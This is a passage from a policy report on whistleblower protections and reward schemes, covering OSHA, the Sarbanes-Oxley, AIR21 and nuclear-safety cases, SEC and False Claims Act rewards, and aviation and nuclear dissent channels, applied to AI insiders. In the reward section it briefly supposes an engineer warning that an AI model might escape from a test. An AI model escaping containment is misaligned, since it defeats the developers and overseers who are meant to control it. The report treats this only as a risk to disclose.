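| The worker moved to federal court | Not counted separately | 11.1% | None | 3.8% |

OSHA ruled for only nine Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers in six years, but settlements became more common. The share of complainants who either won or settled at the OSHA stage rose from 14% to 21%. Employers may have started to settle strong cases that they would once have fought, which would also explain why OSHA had fewer of them left to decide. About one complainant in nine took the case to court, but OSHA's figures do not cover the outcomes there.

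### Delay and the quality of investigations

In the 2025 fiscal year, OSHA received 14,125 complaints under all the whistleblower laws it enforces and opened 3,352 of them as cases, according to its 2027 budget request. Many of the rest belonged with other agencies. The average open case was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier, after special teams had worked through the oldest ones. These averages cover only cases that are still open, so they do not measure how long a case takes from start to finish.

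Older audits give an idea of how OSHA handles whistleblower complaints. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reported that in early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close an investigation, compared with 238 in an audit five years before. An audit of the western region, which includes California, found that 88% of investigations overran the legal time limit, by an average of 634 days, Whistleblower Network News reported. The auditors also found that 96% of the region's investigations lacked at least one essential element. A national audit covering the year to October 2009 had put that share at about 80%, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

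An incomplete investigation usually hurts the worker more than the employer, because the company already has the emails and knows who made the decision. A dismissed engineer may have only her own notes and depends on an investigator to ask for the other evidence.

OSHA's full-time whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026, while the number of cases stayed high. The agency now proposes to keep only workplace safety complaints and pass enforcement of the other 24 laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, AIR21 and section 211, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written for employers, notes that the new office would also take over several unrelated civil rights programmes. The department has not explained how it would run the investigations, so the move could produce specialist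 investigators or cause further delay.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Whistleblowers can get around OSHA by going to court, but this can take a very long time. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS, and financial regulations required him to certify that his work was independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to support their business strategy in his reports. The supervisor, who had just given Murray a glowing performance review, then recommended removing him from the staff. UBS dismissed him in February 2012.

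Murray complained to the Labor Department that August. It took no action, so after the required 180 days he could sue. UBS argued that it had dismissed him for financial reasons, and never claimed that he was bad at his job. In 2017 a jury in New York found in his favour. It decided that his reports had contributed to the dismissal, and that UBS had not shown it would have dismissed him anyway.

In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been asked whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". Requiring proof of that intent would have made every claim under the AIR21 model much harder to win. Companies rarely record a wish to punish someone, and a manager may dismiss a critic without malice, for instance because clients find the critic difficult.

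In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a requirement that whistleblowers prove their employer bore them ill will. They still have to prove that their report contributed to the punishment. The ruling applied to Sarbanes-Oxley, but its reasoning also helps people who sue under other laws with the same test.

The ruling did not end Murray's case. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit ruled by two votes to one that this definition was too broad, and set aside the verdict again. It said a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report affected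 how the dismissal happened, but may not have helped cause it.

The distinction is logical, but it probably did not mislead this jury. During deliberations, the jurors asked whose part in the decision counted. The trial judge answered that they had to find that someone who knew of Murray's reports had affected the decision *because* of them. Judge Myrna Pérez, who dissented, thought no reasonable juror would have misunderstood.

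UBS therefore does not have to pay the $903,300 that the jury awarded Murray, or $1.77 million in legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, as Claims Journal reported in *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). Murray was back before the trial court almost fourteen years after his dismissal.

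His result depended partly on where his case was heard. Anand and colleagues count eight other federal appeals courts that accept the broader definition under AIR21's test, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. A jury there was given similar wording in 2022 and found for the BofI auditor, whose verdict stood. Most of these courts also let a worker use timing to show that her report was a contributing factor, if the employer knew of the report and punished her soon afterward. The Second Circuit does not think this is enough under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act became law with the same test, an engineer dismissed three weeks after her warning would probably find it easier to make her case in San Francisco than in New York.

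### Nuclear power and Walter Tamosaitis

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of nuclear plants, of their contractors and of contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. It covers employees who report nuclear safety violations to their employer or a regulator. It also covers those who refuse to do something unlawful, if they have told the employer why it is unlawful. Most whistleblower laws do not protect such refusals.

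Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the contractor URS, tested the law at Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington state. He managed research for a plant that would turn the site's radioactive waste into glass. In the summer of 2010, Bechtel, the main contractor, was about to declare that it had solved a problem with mixing the waste in the plant's tanks. Poor mixing could let explosive hydrogen collect, or let enough plutonium settle in one place to start a chain reaction. Tamosaitis presented a list of about 50 unresolved issues. Within days, URS took him off the project at Bechtel's request and moved him to a basement office with little to do.

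He complained to the Labor Department that July. After a year without a final decision, he went to federal court, where URS argued that Bechtel had wanted him removed because he had offended some consultants in an email. A judge dismissed his case in 2012. URS laid him off in October 2013, after 44 years with the company and its predecessors. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit revived his claim against URS and ruled that he had a right to a jury trial. AECOM, which had since bought URS, settled for $4.1 million in August 2015 without admitting wrongdoing.

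Tamosaitis did better than most. URS kept paying him for three years after removing him, and the $4.1 million he received was a large sum even after five years of litigation. The company agreed to that settlement once it faced a jury; neither OSHA nor an administrative law judge had awarded him the money.

His safety concerns progressed faster than his legal claim. He had also written to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees such sites. In June 2011 the board concluded that the project's safety culture was flawed and that managers discouraged staff from raising technical concerns. The Department of Energy later paused construction of parts of the plant to resolve technical problems, including mixing. A retaliation law can compensate the whistleblower, but in this case a separate body with its own engineers had to examine the warning.

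### Aviation and John Barnett

AIR21 protects people who report a suspected breach of federal aviation safety rules to their employer or the government. The Labor Department must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, about each complaint. The original law covered airlines and their contractors. Congress explicitly added aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

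John Barnett worked at Boeing for about three decades and was a quality manager at its 787 factory in South Carolina. He said that workers left sharp metal slivers near wiring, that defective parts had disappeared and might have ended up in aircraft, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he tested had failed. He also said managers harassed him and blocked his career for recording such problems. He filed an AIR21 complaint in early 2017 and left the company soon afterwards. Boeing denied retaliating and said it had dealt with the issues he raised.

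A 2017 FAA review upheld part of his account. It established that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and the agency ordered Boeing to correct the problem. Boeing also acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had not worked properly. These findings support his warnings about quality control, but they do not establish that a lost part made an aircraft unsafe or that Boeing punished him for what he reported.

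No judge ever decided whether Boeing had retaliated against Barnett. OSHA took more than three years to dismiss his complaint. He asked for a hearing, which a judge set for June 2024, but he died that March, while he was giving evidence to lawyers in preparation for it. Police in Charleston investigated and concluded that he had taken his own life. His family sued Boeing a year later, blaming its treatment of him for his death, and Boeing settled.

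Seven years passed between Barnett's complaint and his death. AIR21 did not let him move the complaint from the Labor Department to court, however slow the department's process became. An employee of a listed company who had reported a fraud on shareholders could have done so after 180 days.

### Weak claims, settlements and deterrence

OSHA's figures show that by mid-2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066. The Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* quoted lawyers for employers who said most of the complaints were weak. This is plausible for many of them, because filing with OSHA costs nothing and needs no lawyer, and someone who has just lost a job has good reason to try.

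Settlements lower the win rate further because they remove strong claims before a ruling. If 30 of 100 complaints are justified and employers settle 24 of those, OSHA has 76 left to decide. If it makes no mistakes, it will find for the worker in only six of them, or 8%, even though every worker with a justified complaint received something.

But this defence of the system assumes that OSHA can tell good claims from bad ones, and the audits give little reason for confidence. OSHA's statistics also don't show how much the settlements were worth. OSHA counts a settlement as a positive outcome whether the worker got the full amount or accepted a small sum because the rent was due.

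A high settlement rate does not prove that a law protects workers well. The law covering workplace safety complaints is much weaker than the others, yet 27% of complaints under it between 2018 and 2023 ended in settlements, a higher share than under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employers may settle these cases more readily because the workers earn less and the claims are cheaper.

The best argument for the laws is that they deter employers. Statistics on case outcomes miss this effect because they leave out companies that would have dismissed an engineer but decided against it after consulting their lawyers. The laws could still deter many employers even if whistleblowers seldom win, because employers also want to avoid legal fees, bad publicity and the disclosure of embarrassing emails. Surveys suggest that deterrence has limits, though. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's latest US survey, about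 half of those who reported misconduct believed they had suffered retaliation for it.

### Evidence on reporting and misconduct

To measure the effect of legal protection, researchers need to compare similar people with and without it. Few have done this, because Congress usually protects everyone in an industry on the same day.

In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The share exposed by employees did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, although it should have if fear of dismissal had been the main obstacle and the law had removed it. The period after the law was short and contained few cases, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Employees may also have needed years to learn about their new rights, or may have learned how seldom OSHA upheld them.

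Jonas Heese and Gerardo Perez Cavazos, who also worked on the study of whistleblowers' incomes, used a better comparison in a 2021 paper. American states change their unemployment benefits at different times, and higher benefits make dismissal less costly. Employees made more workplace safety complaints to OSHA when their state raised its benefits. This is good evidence that the cost of retaliation keeps some people silent and that lowering it leads to more reports. But the result supports fast payment more than a right to sue, because unemployment benefits came quickly and with little argument, unlike an award under a retaliation law.

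Complaints can also change a company's behaviour even if they don't succeed. Jaron Wilde, an accounting researcher, found that companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts in the following two years than similar companies without complaints. OSHA dismissed most such complaints, so the improvement probably did not depend on a ruling. Directors or auditors may have looked into the allegations once they became formal. Companies might also have improved for other reasons, such as a change of management after a bad year.

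No comparable study seems to show whether section 211 made reactors safer or AIR21 made aircraft safer. Serious accidents are too rare in either industry for researchers to detect the effect of one employment law, especially because regulators changed many other rules in the same decades.

### What makes a law stronger

The four laws in the table all protect reports about safety or fraud, and all send complaints to the Labor Department. They differ in how much a worker must prove and in what she can do if the department does not help her.

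| | Workplace safety law | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| What the worker must show about the report | It made the difference | It contributed | It contributed | It contributed |
| Right to a hearing before a Labor Department judge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to move to federal court | No; only the department can sue | No | After 180 days | After one year |

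The right to move a claim from the department to court is probably the most valuable of these features. It gave Tamosaitis the prospect of a jury, and without it nobody would have decided Murray's claim on the evidence. It places little burden on employers when the department works quickly, because nobody can use it until the time limit has passed. However, it helps only people who can afford a lawyer for several years, so it is more useful alongside a defence fund.

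A longer filing deadline is the easiest improvement to make. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses AIR21's 90-day deadline, the same limit that defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims. People who have just lost a job may spend those three months looking for another before they ask a lawyer about the one they lost.

Clear rules about who and what a law covers matter as much as a burden of proof that favors employees. Most of the employees in Moberly's study lost because of who employed them, what they had reported or when they complained, before anyone applied the contributing-factor test. SB 53's unclear definition of "covered employees" could cause the same problem in California.

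How quickly help arrives may matter more than any of this. Some laws already provide a right to temporary pay or reinstatement, and the evidence on unemployment benefits suggests that this right matters most in the months after dismissal. For foreign workers, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States normally reserves for witnesses and informants who help law enforcement.

Lawmakers could copy another feature of Section 211 for AI. The law forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy from delaying action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. The regulator must act on the hazard even if the worker's claim takes five years.

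## Whether money brings forward people who would stay silent

Rewards give whistleblowers something to gain, in addition to the laws against retaliation and defence funds that reduce their losses. The United States has two large reward schemes, one for fraud against the government and one for breaches of securities law. Both have run long enough for researchers to test whether money leads more people to report.

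### How the two schemes pay

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can file a *qui tam* lawsuit, which means suing a company on the government's behalf and keeping part of the money recovered. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, nearly always through a lawyer, and the Justice Department investigates before deciding whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A $10 million fraud can therefore produce a recovery of $30 million and a reward of $4.5 million to $9 million.

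Whistleblowers filed 1,297 False Claims Act lawsuits in the year to September 2025, breaking the previous record of 980, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. New and older whistleblower lawsuits accounted for $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The government has not collected all of the $6.8 billion. The total includes verdicts under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

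The SEC, the financial regulator, runs the other scheme. Whistleblowers send it a tip and do not have to sue anyone. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. The money comes from a fund financed by offenders' penalties. People who report through a lawyer can stay anonymous, whereas the name of a False Claims Act whistleblower usually becomes public when the court lifts the seal.

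| SEC fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most frequent senders | People rewarded | Total rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 11,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |

The third column matters because two individuals sent about 14,000 tips in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 12,000 in 2025. A reward of roughly $98 million, shared by two other people, skewed the 2024 average upward, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The other 45 recipients averaged about $3.5 million.

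The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the 2026 fiscal year, an average of $2.4 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of that year.

### What a tip is worth

The average value of a tip is the chance of a reward multiplied by the average reward. In 2024 about one tip in 530 earned a reward, which made a tip worth about $10,200. Leaving out the two most frequent senders raises the value to about $23,000. The same calculations for 2025 give $2,200 and $4,000.

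These figures are too low for a typical sender, because the SEC often takes years to pay and used to receive fewer tips. If all the rewards paid in 2024 had been for the roughly 6,900 tips sent in 2020, they would have averaged about $37,000 per tip. The San Francisco engineer in the earlier examples needs $8,000 a month for household bills and health insurance, so that amount would last less than five months.

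An insider with good documents has a much better chance of a reward than the average person who submits a tip. Suppose the engineer has evidence of securities fraud, a 20% chance of a reward and an expected payment of $2.4 million if she succeeds. Her tip is worth $480,000 on average, more than the $270,000 that a two-year retaliation case might cost her. But she has an 80% chance of receiving nothing, and a reward may take five years to arrive, while her savings will run out in nine months.

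Even a successful whistleblower may not be paid until the offender pays. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes someone who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money from the offender.

In their study of whistleblowers' incomes, Dey and colleagues estimated that people who use the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000. This is more than twice the $55,000 to $65,000 that the typical whistleblower in the study would lose over ten years, but only about three months of median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. Bankhead reported that many in a group of drug-industry whistleblowers felt their payments did not match their sacrifices, even though the median payment was $3 million.

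### Evidence that rewards increase reporting

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged corporate frauds. Employees exposed no larger share of them after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which offered protection but no money. To see what difference money makes, the paper compares health care with other industries. Health-care employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act because the government pays many medical bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere.

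The gap is large, but the reward may not explain all of it. Nurses and billing clerks may see fraud more easily than employees in other industries, and may care more about it when it affects patients. Also, only a minority of the 216 cases came from health care.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), dealt with this problem by comparing reporting under the same law when the reward changed. Federal appeals courts sometimes interpret the False Claims Act differently, and each court's rulings bind only its own region. The study used rulings that raised whistleblowers' financial incentives. It drew on more than 5,000 lawsuits, according to a law firm's summary, Waters Kraus' *Do Cash-for-Whistleblower Programs Really Work?* When incentives rose, people filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer, joined a larger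 share of the cases and settled a larger share.

This is the best evidence that money brings forward people who would otherwise stay silent. Part of the increase may come from lawyers, who usually work for a share of the reward and can afford to take more cases when it grows. That still helps whistleblowers, because a lawyer paid from the reward charges nothing at the start, but it only works if the lawyer expects a large recovery. The study also cannot show how people would respond to a first reward in a field that had never offered one.

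Experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can randomly choose who is offered money. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The stakes are unrealistic, though, because an experimenter can offer participants a few dollars for reporting and take a few away as retaliation, but cannot threaten their careers or cancel their shares.

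Money was one motive in eight of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, even though only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. It may have been the only motive for one whistleblower, Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Rewards may also deter fraud. According to Chicago Booth, a business school, research by Lee found that companies' exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC scheme had a similar effect, but Congress created it together with new protection against retaliation, so the reward may not explain all of that effect.

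The cost of paying whistleblowers is clearest in health-care fraud. The government recovered $9.3 billion in 379 cases between 1996 and 2005 and paid whistleblowers a little over $1 billion of it, or about 11% (Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers' impact on health care fraud examined by Annals of Internal Medicine*). The benefit may be larger than the recoveries. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined Medicare payments after four groups of lawsuits, and Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study* puts the government's savings at ten times the settlements. These figures show that the reports are valuable, but not how many of them the government would have received without paying.

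### How large a reward should be

In a 2016 economic model that Beri and Baker summarise, Yehonatan Givati found that the best reward rises with the offender's expected gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's personal cost of reporting.

Suppose a company would gain $30 million by breaking a law and would pay a $100 million penalty if caught. If it cares only about money, it will obey only if the chance of being caught exceeds 30%. If the gain rises to $60 million, the chance has to exceed 60%, so the government needs more insiders to report and has to offer them more. The government also has to offer more to an engineer who might lose $1.5 million in pay and shares than to a clerk who might lose $50,000.

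A frontier developer that skips safety tests might release a model months before its rivals, and engineers who report it could lose a lot of equity. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage of the penalties than the SEC does, unless the penalties are so large that the SEC's percentage would be enough.

The reward must stay below the penalty. If the penalty were $10 million and the reward $12 million, a company and its employee could agree to break the law, report it and share the $2 million profit. With a $2 million reward, they would lose $8 million between them.

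In the earlier calculation, the engineer was $360,000 short of finding disclosure worthwhile. With a 30% chance of success, she would need a reward of $1.2 million to make up the difference. At the SEC's maximum share of 30%, this would require a penalty of $4 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It does not offer whistleblowers a 30% share, but if it did, one violation would earn her at most $300,000. At her 30% chance of success, that reward would be worth $90,000, leaving her $270,000 short. A single $1 million fine would also not qualify under the SEC's rule, which requires penalties of more than $1 million.

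### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips from the whole AI industry. Rewards are its first incentive. The office would also accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website, and advise people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a breach. Anti-retaliation rules would protect its sources, and the office could offer witness protection in cases involving threats of violence.

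The office would need enough staff to sort the tips and enough publicity for engineers to know about it and trust it. Beri and Baker recommend mandatory training and public endorsements, because earlier schemes started slowly. They also suggest that governments start small and add laws over time, since a very generous scheme could give companies an argument against other regulation, such as compulsory audits.

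They would consider paying less to people such as auditors, who already have good reason to look for wrongdoing. That exception could cause trouble at AI companies, where safety researchers are also paid to find dangers, but not to report them to the government. If the office treated these researchers like auditors, it would offer less money to the people who know most about the dangers.

The proposal depends on having rules to enforce. Beri and Baker have in mind domestic AI regulation, export controls on AI chips and future international agreements. The San Francisco engineer who warned that a model might escape from a test had not seen anyone break a law. The office could read her warning and protect her, but it could not pay her, because the award is 30% of the penalty and there would be no penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not pay her either. The National Whistleblower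 Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually creates rewards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

Some AI insiders can use the existing schemes. An engineer at a listed company, or at one registered with the SEC, might earn a reward by showing that the company misled investors about its technology. One at a government contractor might use the False Claims Act if the company charged for safety work it had not done. Walter Tamosaitis, the nuclear engineer at Hanford, brought such a case with two colleagues, alongside his retaliation claim. In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM settled it for $125 million without a finding of liability. At the minimum share of 15%, the whistleblowers would have received about $19 million between them. They could claim a share because the government was paying for the plant; the possible danger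 alone would not have entitled them to one.

Lawmakers could make more disclosures eligible for rewards by turning more safety duties into law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the United States approves new aircraft designs, would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training and releasing the largest models. Training without permission would break the law, and an insider who revealed it could claim part of any fine.

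A government could also pay a fixed sum for a warning that experts confirm, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Software companies already run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. Ten payments of $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Taxpayers would have to provide the money, since there would be no penalties to draw on, and officials would have to judge the danger without a court's findings. But a fixed payment would reward someone who prevented an accident, whereas a share of a penalty tends to pay most when the harm has already happened.

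### False reports

Critics fear that rewards will attract false or worthless accusations. The schemes do attract a lot of poor material. Two people sent 12,000 tips in 2025, and that year the SEC denied awards to 275 people and permanently barred five for making frivolous claims.

A worthless tip wastes officials' time, but it earns the tipster nothing unless it leads to a penalty. False reports that succeed are a greater danger because they weaken the incentive to obey the law. In the example of the $100 million penalty, suppose the government catches 40% of companies that break the law and never punishes an innocent one. Breaking the law then costs a company $40 million on average, more than the $30 million it would gain. If the government also wrongly punished 15% of innocent companies, obeying the law would cost $15 million on average. Breaking it would then cost only $25 million more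 than obeying it, which is less than the $30 million gain, so the company would do better by breaking the law. An AI office would therefore need staff who can tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) noted in an earlier version of their paper that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, which raised concern about weak claims. But the later comparison suggests that money did not make the problem worse. The government joined and settled larger shares of the lawsuits when incentives were higher, and both shares would have fallen if the money had mainly attracted weak cases. Dyck and his colleagues likewise found no evidence that the stronger incentives in health care had led to more frivolous suits.

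The False Claims Act may have an advantage here because it makes whistleblowers go to court. A lawsuit costs more than a tip, and a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds has good reason to refuse a weak case. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* models how a court-based scheme might separate good information from bad better than an agency-run one. This screening would also exclude an engineer with a serious warning but no prospect of a large recovery.

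### Moral motives

Payment might also discourage people who would have reported out of conscience. Psychologists and economists call this motivational crowding, and ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes academics' concern that it could affect whistleblowers. Someone who saw reporting as a duty may start to see it as a transaction, or worry that colleagues will see it that way.

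Wallmeier found that experiments on this question conflict. Outside the laboratory, lawsuits rose when incentives grew, which suggests that money attracted more people than it put off, at least where a reward already existed. All 26 drug-industry whistleblowers in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* said the reward had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. They had an obvious reason to say so, but only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. Most of the others had first looked for a lawyer over another matter, such as unfair treatment at work, or sued after friends or relatives encouraged them.

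A reward can harm a whistleblower's credibility even if it does not change her motives. A company's lawyers will tell a jury that she stands to make millions. Documents and test logs reduce this problem because a reward does not make them less accurate. A whistleblower who objects to the money can decline to claim it.

### Internal reporting and delay

Companies object that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, proposes limiting rewards to 10% of the recovery for people who sue without first reporting internally. It also proposes capping every reward at $15 million, which would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years.

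The cap would do little harm to most potential whistleblowers, since $15 million is ten times what the engineer in the earlier calculation might lose. The 10% limit is harder to defend because it would penalise the people with the best reasons for reporting outside the company. Whistleblowers reported internally first in only half of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, but they were more likely to skip this step at badly run companies. Such companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

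Among the drug-industry whistleblowers, 18 of the 22 who worked for the accused company had first tried to fix the problem internally. The SEC encourages internal reporting but doesn't require it, and may raise the award percentage for whistleblowers who used their employer's reporting channel.

Large rewards could also make managers more secretive. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. The manager shares the information when the reward is moderate, but may hide a defect when the reward is very large, for fear that the worker will report it. Both repairs and reports can then fall. The model has not been tested at AI companies, but the risk seems real there because safety teams depend on colleagues telling them about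 strange results.

Whistleblowers may also delay on purpose, because a fraud that continues for another year usually leads to a larger penalty and so a larger reward. The SEC discourages this by cutting the reward percentage for unreasonable delay, which it did in eight cases in 2025. The risk that someone else will report first also gives people a reason to hurry. Delay would do more damage in AI than in finance, where investors can get some of their money back, because nobody can recall a stolen model.

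### Rewards and early help

We can learn little from the evidence on rewards about defence funds or help with living costs, because a reward is large but late and uncertain, while a grant is small but can arrive during the case and does not depend on winning. An engineer with $100,000 in savings might prefer $50,000 now to a 20% chance of $2.4 million in five years, although the average payout from the second option is almost ten times as large.

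No published study seems to have measured whether a defence fund leads more people to report. The nearest evidence is that safety complaints rose when American states increased unemployment benefits, but those benefits are a legal right, whereas the existing funds decide case by case. The grants to former Soviet weapons scientists are less relevant, since they paid people to do other work, not to disclose anything.

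Funds and rewards could support each other. Suppose a fund paid $270,000 to each of ten engineers, who each had a 20% chance of winning a reward, and asked the winners to repay it. On average, two would win and repay $540,000 of the $2.7 million. Donors would still have to cover the other four-fifths, and the full amount for any engineer whose warning leads to no penalty.

A fund could test its own effect by offering guaranteed help to employees of some companies a year before employees of others, choosing the order at random. It could then compare how many people in each group asked for advice and went on to report. The main difficulty is the small number of cases. The Signals Network supported only about nine people from technology and AI in 2025, so a fund of that size might need many years to detect even a large effect.

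## Whether dissent procedures work inside technical organisations

Companies' preference for internal channels would be easier to accept if good procedures for hearing dissent made most outside reports unnecessary. There is evidence on whether they do, because aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have used such procedures for decades.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

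The FAA wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it could also fine them and suspend their licences. It recognised that its role as enforcer would discourage people from trusting a reporting scheme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and let NASA run it as a neutral third party from April 1976.

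A report goes through five steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident to NASA, giving their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and check whether it describes a crime or an accident. They pass those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. It cannot order them to act.
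4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of the name.
5. NASA removes other identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

The stamped strip can protect a pilot who has broken a rule from a fine or suspension. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, sent the report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The incident must also not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence against the pilot.

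NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, compared with 400 a month when the system began. It has since put the total at more than 2.3 million. Few reports lead to a direct warning. NASA was on course to issue 243 alerts in 2023, or one for every 440 reports, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). Some years ago Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that analysts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, because funding had not risen since 1997.

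The other reports can still reveal patterns. An early NASA study of ASRS reports found that paperwork and conversation were distracting airline crews at critical moments. In 1981, after accidents had also drawn attention to the problem, the FAA banned non-essential activity in airline cockpits below 10,000 feet. In the early 1990s, engineers used ASRS reports, among other data, to reduce false alarms from new collision-warning equipment. NASA's *Supporting Statement* describes a similar system that the agency now runs for railways.

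The number of reports depends on how often pilots report mistakes as well as how many they make, so it does not show how dangerous flying is. Suppose pilots make 1,000 dangerous mistakes in one year and report 20% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 30%. Reports rise from 200 to 240 even though flying has become safer. NASA called the 2023 record a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A fall in reports is also ambiguous. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, a safety group for charter airlines, reported that submissions to the group's programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It attributed the fall to better safety and the end of winter weather, but acknowledged that fewer people may have been taking part.

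The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is good evidence that people will report mistakes to someone they trust. But pilots send their reports to an organisation outside the airline, so ASRS does little to show that internal channels are enough.

### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, lets its employees file a "non-concurrence" against a draft decision or a "differing professional opinion" against one the agency has already made.

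Under the NRC's (2023) rules, someone who wants to file a differing opinion normally has to talk to the managers concerned first. The filer then describes the decision they dispute, why they think it is wrong and what could happen if it stands. A panel, usually of three experts, reviews the case. The filer can suggest members, and no member should have authority over the filer. The panel agrees a written summary of the concerns with the filer before it investigates, and it must ignore the filer's motives and qualifications.

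A senior official then decides the case and gives written reasons, but doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. An earlier NRC review (2002) had recommended creating an appeal stage and doing more to reduce fear of retaliation. Filers who want to stay confidential can ask a manager to act as a surrogate, submitting the opinion and passing messages between them and the panel.

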